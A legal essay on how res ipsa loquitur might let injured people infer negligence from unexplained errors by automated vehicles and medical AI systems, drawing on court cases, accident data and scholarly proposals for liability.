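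Now suppose that the taxi swerves on a dry, empty road and hits the cyclist, and the log doesn't show why. Here Casey relies on res ipsa loquitur itself. If nothing suggests that the cyclist's own negligence was solely responsible, she can take her case to the jury without identifying a fault in the taxi. The manufacturer can then produce evidence that clears it, such as proof that debris had just smashed a sensor. If it can't, the jury may hold it liable. Casey calls the doctrine "information-forcing" in such cases, but how much pressure it puts on the manufacturer to disclose evidence depends on the state. He acknowledges in a footnote that most states allow the jury to infer negligence but don't require it to, so the manufacturer might offer no evidence and still win.

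Courts have already faced this problem with aircraft. Vladeck describes *Nelson v American Airlines* (1968), in which a passenger was hurt when an airliner suddenly descended, possibly because of its autopilot. A California appeals court applied res ipsa loquitur against the airline, which could rebut the inference by showing that the autopilot had not caused the descent or that the cause could not have been prevented. In *Ferguson v Bombardier* (2007), the claimants blamed the autopilot for the crash of a military cargo plane. Their claim failed because the court thought it equally credible that the crew had loaded the plane badly and a gust of wind had brought it down, an explanation that fitted the flight recorder data. Recorder data can therefore help a manufacturer even without identifying the cause, if they are consistent with an explanation that doesn't involve the manufacturer's fault.

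If the taxi's manufacturer could not explain the swerve but could prove that it had tested the system thoroughly, it would still be liable under Vladeck's rule, whereas a jury applying an ordinary version of res ipsa loquitur could decide that it had taken reasonable care. Casey mentions only "exculpatory evidence" and does not say whether a record of careful testing would qualify. He adds that manufacturers are best placed to bear the burden, which is one of Vladeck's reasons for strict liability. Casey and Vladeck are closer on unexplained crashes than Casey's criticism of stricter regimes suggests.

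That criticism is stronger against broader proposals. In 2018, a human driver in Arizona ran a red light, crossed three lanes and hit an automated van belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company. Casey objects that a rule that ignores fault would make Waymo pay for this crash, raising the price of a potentially safer service and sparing the careless driver. Vladeck's rule would not make Waymo pay, because the cause of the crash was obvious. A broader strict liability rule could also avoid this result if it let the manufacturer plead the other driver's negligence.

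The remaining combination is an unexplained collision between automated cars. Casey expects very few of these and points out that the scholars who worry about them give no concrete example. Passengers would claim on the fleet's insurance, as taxi passengers do, and the manufacturers could argue among themselves over reimbursement. But a bystander hit by the wreckage may not have that cover, and the inference of fault could fail against both manufacturers if neither was more likely than not to be responsible.

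### The California reports

Casey supports his theory with the accident reports that manufacturers must file in California. At least 120 accidents involving automated vehicles occurred there between January 2014 and September 2018, and in 86 of them the car was driving itself. The automated system was at fault in two of the 86. Casey found no significant dispute over fault in any of them, except possibly Nilsson's, and no sign that any had gone to trial.

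The figures are good evidence that people caused most of these accidents, but they are little help with the hard cases. A court can blame a driver who runs into the back of a stationary car without any theory of inference. Casey says that nobody had formally applied res ipsa loquitur to an automated vehicle. The reports also came from the manufacturers. And the 34 accidents he sets aside, because the car was not driving itself at the time, may include some in which a safety driver took over just before impact, which would be among the most informative.

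A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles without a safety driver, many more than the earlier data. It counted nine claims for property damage and two for injury, both still open. Human drivers would have produced many times more claims over the same distance. The low number of claims is encouraging for road safety, but it gives courts few chances to decide what an unexplained crash by an automated car implies.

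### Toyota and sudden acceleration

Casey uses the Toyota cases to show that inference works when software is probably to blame. Drivers claimed that their cars had accelerated by themselves, and long investigations failed to identify a precise cause. According to Casey, jurors in the federal litigation applied res ipsa loquitur and found for the claimants.

Vladeck's account, which Casey cites, describes two separate cases from October 2013. In Oklahoma, a jury awarded $3 million, and Vladeck says it applied res ipsa loquitur. In California, a federal court refused to dismiss a different driver's claim before trial. It held that a jury could reasonably infer that the car had kept accelerating despite her braking, but it did not decide whether Toyota was liable. Toyota then moved to settle about 400 injury cases.

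In the Oklahoma case, the claimants' software expert, Michael Barr, had spent months examining Toyota's source code, and he told the jury about flaws that could make a car accelerate. The federal court noted that much of the evidence before it came from experts. The claimants still had to rely on inference, because nobody could prove that a particular flaw had caused a particular crash, but they did so after the kind of searching review that Casey says claimants can avoid.

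Toyota had received more than 60,000 complaints of sudden acceleration, which also helped the claimants. Vladeck thinks an inference of defect is reasonable when a failure recurs in a common pattern. One unexplained swerve by one taxi is much weaker evidence, so a cyclist might do better to ask for the records of the whole fleet, in case other taxis have swerved in the same way.

### Who was in control?

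Casey considers the control requirement a minor problem. Like Prosser, he thinks the phrase "exclusive control" is misleading, and he would ask instead whether anyone expected a human to intervene at the critical moment. If not, responsibility passes to the manufacturer, except in unusual cases such as poor maintenance or a modification made after the sale.

This works well for a robotaxi fleet that one company owns, maintains and updates, but less well for a privately owned car. Vladeck notes that sensors degrade and that software and maps need regular updates, often from several companies. If the owner skipped an update, the manufacturer can point to that as another possible cause, and the claimant would have to produce enough evidence to exclude it.

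Casey's test also puts a heavy burden on drivers who use assistance systems. He concluded that the driver in the 2016 Florida crash, by ignoring Autopilot's warnings, ruled out any claim that Tesla failed to warn him. In *Benavides v Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami took a different view of a similar case. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo while its driver reached for a dropped phone, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. In August 2025, the jury held the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The jury found that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate, so the claimants did not need res ipsa loquitur.

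### When the company holds the log

*Benavides* also exposed a weakness in Casey's reliance on logs. Shortly after the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of data about it. Tesla told the claimants for years that it could not find this data, until their expert recovered a copy from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. Casey had predicted that manufacturers would keep careful records because most of the records would clear them, but a company has much less reason to search hard for a record that would lose it a case.

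A partial record can also mislead. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber released dashcam video in which she seemed to step out of the shadows, and the police chief said no human could have reacted in time. Casey points out that this was the wrong comparison, because radar and lidar work in the dark. Federal investigators later learned from the system's record of its classifications that the sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software had never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Casey says investigators can judge conduct without examining the software, but the decisive evidence in this case was a record of what the software had been doing.

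The investigators also found that Uber's safety driver had been looking at her phone. They named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. Even with an excellent log, a court would still have to decide how to divide responsibility between her and Uber.

Cruise's robotaxi business ended not long after a similar dispute. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's vehicle regulator said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play it in full over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging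 because they were relying on the video to show it. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators.

Res ipsa loquitur does not require anyone to preserve or hand over the log. In the United States, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it, which is hard to prove. The European directive is more generous to claimants, since a defendant's failure to disclose relevant evidence can itself trigger a presumption of defect. A presumption of that kind would be fairer than one based on the software's opacity, because a manufacturer that cannot explain its software can still keep the log.

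## Medical AI: which errors speak of negligence, and whose negligence

When a hospital's AI system misses a tumour, the patient's records usually show what the system reported and what the doctors did about it, but it is hard to decide whether anyone was careless. Courts can compare an automated car's log with the traffic rules, but no rule specifies which shadows on a scan a system must recognise, and careful radiologists miss tumours too. Benjamin Bartlett examines this problem in a 2024 article on clinical negligence in England. He thinks res ipsa loquitur is probably the best option existing law offers an injured patient, and he would apply it against the hospital.

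### Why the inference falls on the hospital

Bartlett begins with the doctor, who receives the system's advice and decides what to do. Under English law, a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided that the opinion has a logical basis. If regulators have approved a system and it reads scans as well as a specialist, following its advice will usually be accepted practice. The system also gives no reasons that the doctor could dispute, and Bartlett compares this to being overruled by a senior colleague. He concludes that doctors should not ordinarily be found negligent for following AI, although one who followed plainly absurd advice still might be.

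He also thinks developers are unlikely to owe patients a duty of care, at least while their systems advise clinicians rather than patients. In new kinds of cases, English courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the relationship was close enough, and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. A developer would argue that a doctor stood between its software and the patient.

This is the least convincing part of the argument. Bartlett discusses *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a ginger beer manufacturer owed a duty to a woman whose drink contained a decomposing snail. One reason was that the bottle was opaque, so the café owner could not have found the snail. A doctor who cannot inspect a model's reasoning is in much the same position as the café owner. Bartlett answers that snails never belong in ginger beer, whereas even a good diagnostic system makes errors. That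 difference affects whether the developer was careless, but a developer can owe a duty without breaching it.

The hospital, or the NHS trust that runs it, is an easier target. It is liable for its employees' negligence and owes patients its own duty to provide a safe system of care. In the United States, patients also have reason to sue the hospital because the manufacturer is harder to sue. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, explain that the stricter form of federal approval for a medical device would probably block product liability claims against its manufacturer. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor may not have to warn the patient. Duffourc and Gerke treat this doctrine mainly as a defence to claims about warnings, but Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability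 Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, write that it stops patients from suing the manufacturer directly.

Res ipsa loquitur also requires evidence that points to the hospital. Bartlett thinks the hospital controls the system because the hospital can always switch it off, and should do so if it doubts the system's accuracy. Schweikart (2021), in *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?*, is less sure, because many companies may have built the system's parts, and perhaps neither the hospital nor any of those companies clearly controls it. His objection matters most in courts that still require exclusive control. Under the Third Restatement's wording, which he quotes, the hospital need only be the relevant member of the class whose negligence ordinarily causes such errors.

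### Two systems that are right 99% of the time

Bartlett finds no good standard for judging an AI system's error. Doctors are a poor comparison because they and AI systems fail differently. A system may detect an irregular heartbeat from smartwatch data, which no doctor could do by eye, and then make a mistake that a medical student would avoid. Once hospitals have handed a task over entirely to AI, there may be no doctors still doing it to compare the system with.

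Comparing one system with another works little better. Suppose two systems each misclassify 100 of 10,000 patients. Because they learned from different data, they may fail almost entirely different people. A patient whose cancer the first system missed could prove that the second would have found it, but that would not show that the first was worse, since it finds cancers that the second misses. Bartlett makes an exception for a hospital that keeps an obsolete system when a better one is available and affordable, but there the hospital's fault is failing to replace the system.

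He adds that the idea of a "reasonable computer" makes little sense for a locked model, whose settings stay fixed between updates. A careless doctor should have acted differently and can learn to, but a locked model will repeat its mistake if given the same scan. Sundholm (2025) describes the latest and most powerful medical systems as adaptive, meaning that they change as they learn. The version that misread a scan in March may therefore no longer exist when an expert tests the system in June.

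Res ipsa loquitur appeals to Bartlett because the patient would not have to prove what a competent doctor or a comparable system would have done. She would only have to show that such an error does not ordinarily happen without negligence. He thinks this would be easy to show if, for example, an inexplicable AI error led a hospital to discharge someone who needed treatment.

But on Kaye's reasoning, a court applying the word "ordinarily" still has to compare how often the error happens in careful hospitals and in careless ones.

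### Which errors suggest negligence

Suppose hospitals use AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, and a fifth of them test and maintain their systems carelessly. The careful hospitals' systems miss 5% of small bleeds and the careless hospitals' miss 6%. The table applies the probability formula to a million patients with such bleeds. It also covers a much stranger error, in which an image fails to upload and the system reports the blank file as a normal scan.

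| | Misses a small bleed | Reports a blank file as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with careful hospitals | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Error rate with careless hospitals | 6% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Errors per million patients | 52,000 | 208 |
| Errors that negligence caused | 2,000 (4%) | 198 (95%) |

A court that inferred negligence from every missed bleed would be wrong 96% of the time. It would usually be right to infer negligence from the blank file, because careful hospitals almost never let that happen. The seriousness of the injury doesn't change either probability, since a small bleed that a good system missed can kill someone just as a blank file can. This counts against Bartlett's suggestion that the harm from a misdiagnosis will itself be tangible evidence of negligence.

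Schweikart quotes another scholar's warning that res ipsa loquitur probably fails when the harm is unexplainable, untraceable and rare. But rarity need not be an obstacle, since the blank-file error is the rarer of the two errors and much stronger evidence of negligence. The inference is hard to draw when nobody knows how often the error happens at careful hospitals.

A patient can sometimes strengthen the inference of negligence by describing the error more precisely. Bartlett notes that cancer detection systems have performed worse on dark skin. Suppose 80% of hospitals check for this, and their systems miss 5% of skin cancers in dark-skinned patients. The other 20% negligently never check, and their systems miss 40%. Negligence then causes 58% of the missed cancers in that group, which is enough to meet the civil standard of proof, even if the two kinds of hospital have similar error rates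 overall.

### An error with a traceable cause

Experts can sometimes find the source of an error without following the model's calculations. Duffourc and Gerke describe a system trained on medical records to estimate pneumonia patients' risk. It rated patients with asthma as low risk. Hospitals had given those patients more intensive care because of their asthma, so more of them recovered, and the model linked the good results to the asthma instead of the treatment. A hospital that used its ratings to allocate intensive care could have withheld that care from patients who badly needed it.

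A patient harmed in this way would hardly need res ipsa loquitur. An expert could enter the same patient's data with and without asthma and show that asthma lowered the estimated risk. The patient could then point to a specific failure to ask whether the records reflected the disease or the treatment.

She might still not know whom to blame. The developer chose the data and could have asked a lung specialist to review the ratings. The hospital could have tested the model before using it, and some hospitals supply the training records or build the model themselves. A doctor who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous might have noticed that the rating looked wrong.

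### The unconscious patient

English and American courts have long dealt with patients who could not say which member of staff had injured them. The leading English case is *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), in which a man went into hospital with two stiff fingers and came out with four stiff fingers and a useless hand. Lord Justice Denning thought the hospital had to explain this. It was responsible for everyone who had treated the hand, so the patient did not have to identify which of them had been careless.

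Later English judges were less receptive to res ipsa loquitur. In *Ratcliffe v Plymouth and Torbay Health Authority* (1998), Lord Justice Hobhouse said that it raises no presumption and is usually of little use once both sides have called experts. In *Thomas v Curley* (2013), a surgeon removing a gallbladder had injured the patient's bile duct some distance from the site of the operation. The Court of Appeal still held that the injury called for an explanation, but denied that this had anything to do with res ipsa loquitur. Bartlett thinks the difference is only one of wording, and he seems right, since the court reasoned from the type of injury, as courts do under res ipsa loquitur.

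He compares the patient of an opaque AI system to a patient under anaesthetic, because neither can know what went wrong. They are alike in that respect, but these surgical patients also had injuries that careful surgeons rarely cause. A patient whose cancer goes undetected was already ill, and careful people miss cancers every day.

The California Supreme Court's *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944) took the inference further than *Cassidy*. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed under anaesthetic and woke with pain near his right shoulder, which developed into paralysis and muscle wasting. He sued the surgeon, the doctor who had diagnosed him, the anaesthetist, the hospital's owner and nurses. They did not all work for the same employer, and Ybarra could not say who or what had hurt him. The court held that everyone who had any control over his body, or over the things that might have injured it,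 could be called on to explain their conduct. A second trial ended in judgment against all the defendants, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v Spangard* (1949).

Neither Bartlett nor Schweikart argues that a patient could use this reasoning against a developer, a hospital and a doctor together, but some of it fits such a claim. The California Supreme Court stressed that the defendants had practical access to the evidence and the patient did not. The same is true in the blank-file case, where the developer knows which checks its software runs on incoming images, the hospital has the network logs, and the doctor knows whether she opened the file. The court also said that the test had become the right to control something, not actual control, which supports Bartlett's point about the off switch.

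The developer would have good grounds for distinguishing Ybarra. The defendants there owed the patient a duty because he had been in their care, and a software company could deny owing such a duty. The court also limited its holding to unusual injuries that patients receive while unconscious and under treatment. Ybarra's injury strongly suggested that someone had been negligent because it was to a healthy part of his body that nobody was treating, but a missed small bleed doesn't support the same inference, even if the patient names more defendants. The extension therefore makes sense only for gross errors, and only in courts that accept that the developer owes the patient a duty.

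Schweikart considers a broader way to hold the whole group responsible, Vladeck's "common enterprise" liability. Companies that worked towards a common end would share liability, and no one would have to sort out their individual faults. Sullivan and Schweikart would include everyone involved in using and implementing the system. This would cover the missed bleed as well as the blank file, because it does not depend on the error suggesting negligence. It would also make a careful hospital pay part of the damages for a developer's mistake.

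### Surgical robots in court

Lawsuits over the da Vinci surgical robot show how American courts decide what to infer when a medical machine fails, although this robot copies the surgeon's hand movements and makes no diagnosis. In *Mracek v Bryn Mawr Hospital* (Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2009), the robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation in 2005 and eventually stopped working. The surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments after a delay of about 45 minutes. The patient, Roland Mracek, was left with erectile dysfunction and lasting pain, and sued the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical.

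The court rejected Mracek's argument that the error messages made the defect obvious. It accepted that jurors could judge a chicken-cutting machine with unguarded blades without an expert, but thought they would need one to decide whether a surgical robot was defective. His alternative claim, under the malfunction doctrine, also failed because he had not ruled out other reasonable causes and had no evidence that the breakdown had injured him.

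In *Mracek v Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), the patient appealed only on the malfunction doctrine, so the Third Circuit never considered res ipsa loquitur. It upheld the decision against him, mainly because nothing connected the robot's failure to his erectile dysfunction. His surgeon had chosen the robot to reduce the risk of that condition, which implies that the operation carried the risk even when everything worked. Patients who sue over a missed diagnosis have the same difficulty proving causation, since they must show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

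In *A Broken Theory*, Beglinger (2019) responds to *Mracek* by proposing that when a surgical robot malfunctions during normal use, courts should infer a defect and presume that nothing else reasonably explains the malfunction, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Patients would then not have to investigate a machine they never saw working. The presumption would probably not have saved Mracek's claim, though, because it covers the cause of the malfunction but not the cause of his injury.

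A burn is easier to connect to the robot, but those cases have had mixed results. Mealey's (2020), a legal news service, reported that a California federal judge had allowed a woman burned by a da Vinci robot during a hysterectomy to continue with her defect claims. Another U.S. District Court ruled for Intuitive before trial on Elmitha Pierre's claim that faulty insulation had burned her bowel during a hysterectomy.

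### What the hospital would have to prove

In England, a hospital that cannot explain an injury can still defeat the inference of negligence by showing that it took all reasonable care. With AI, it could show that it chose an approved system, tested it on its own patients, trained its staff, installed updates and kept track of errors. Duffourc and Gerke describe similar duties for American hospitals in selecting, implementing and maintaining AI.

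Bartlett worries that this defence may be too easy. He argues that the hospital chose to use a complex and partly autonomous tool in its decisions, and that serious misdiagnosis would not ordinarily occur without negligence. The second claim is wrong for errors like the missed bleed. A hospital whose records show the same error rate as its careful peers has a good defence, even if it does not know why the system missed this particular bleed.

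The hospital might instead blame the developer. Bartlett would require some evidence for this, not just a theory, and he points out that the hospital would find the developer's mistakes as hard to prove as the patient would. If the hospital succeeded, the patient could be left with nobody to sue, because in Bartlett's view developers owe patients no duty. English law might still let the patient sue the hospital. A hospital's duty to its patients is "non-delegable", meaning that it can remain responsible when it pays an outsider to provide part of their care. A court could treat a company whose software reads scans as such an outsider, and hold the hospital liable for the company's negligence.

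Duffourc and Gerke list four conditions for using res ipsa loquitur against an American healthcare provider. Three are the familiar ones, and the fourth is that the provider must be in a better position than the patient to explain the accident. A hospital using a black-box system would meet this condition only if a court accepted an explanation of why it bought the system and how it checked the system.

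They do not apply the doctrine to their own example, in which a system reads head scans without a radiologist, nobody reviews the scans it marks as normal, and it misses something. They write that even if the hospital had used the system on the wrong kind of patient, proving that this caused the error might require a highly technical study of the model. They want American evidence rules to address such problems and recommend learning from two European proposals. One became the product liability directive. The other, the AI Liability Directive, was withdrawn. It would have been of limited help in hospitals because its presumption did not cover harm that followed when a person assessed the AI's advice and then acted on it, which is how most doctors use AI.

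### A remedy at the judge's discretion

Bartlett calls res ipsa loquitur the "least bad option". It needs no new legislation, but English judges apply it case by case. He expects them to reserve it for errors that look indefensible, because they will not want to find negligence every time a system is wrong. Lawyers would struggle to predict the outcome, which would make cases harder to settle, and some patients would get no compensation. But if the aim is to identify negligence, judges would be right to be selective, because gross errors are the ones that suggest it.

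The alternatives Schweikart mentions are strict liability, no-fault compensation, shared insurance and legal personality for the AI. Legal personality would achieve the least. Schweikart notes that the AI would need insurance and probably its own standard of care, so a patient suing it for negligence would still have to ask what a reasonable computer would have done.

No-fault compensation would make a much bigger difference. In the brain scan example, negligence caused 2,000 of the 52,000 missed bleeds, so even a court that never made a mistake would leave 50,000 patients without compensation. A no-fault scheme could pay every patient whom the delay had harmed. But if it covered only AI, a patient whose bleed was missed by a careful radiologist would still get nothing, and a hospital could pay more compensation after switching to a system that missed fewer bleeds than its doctors.
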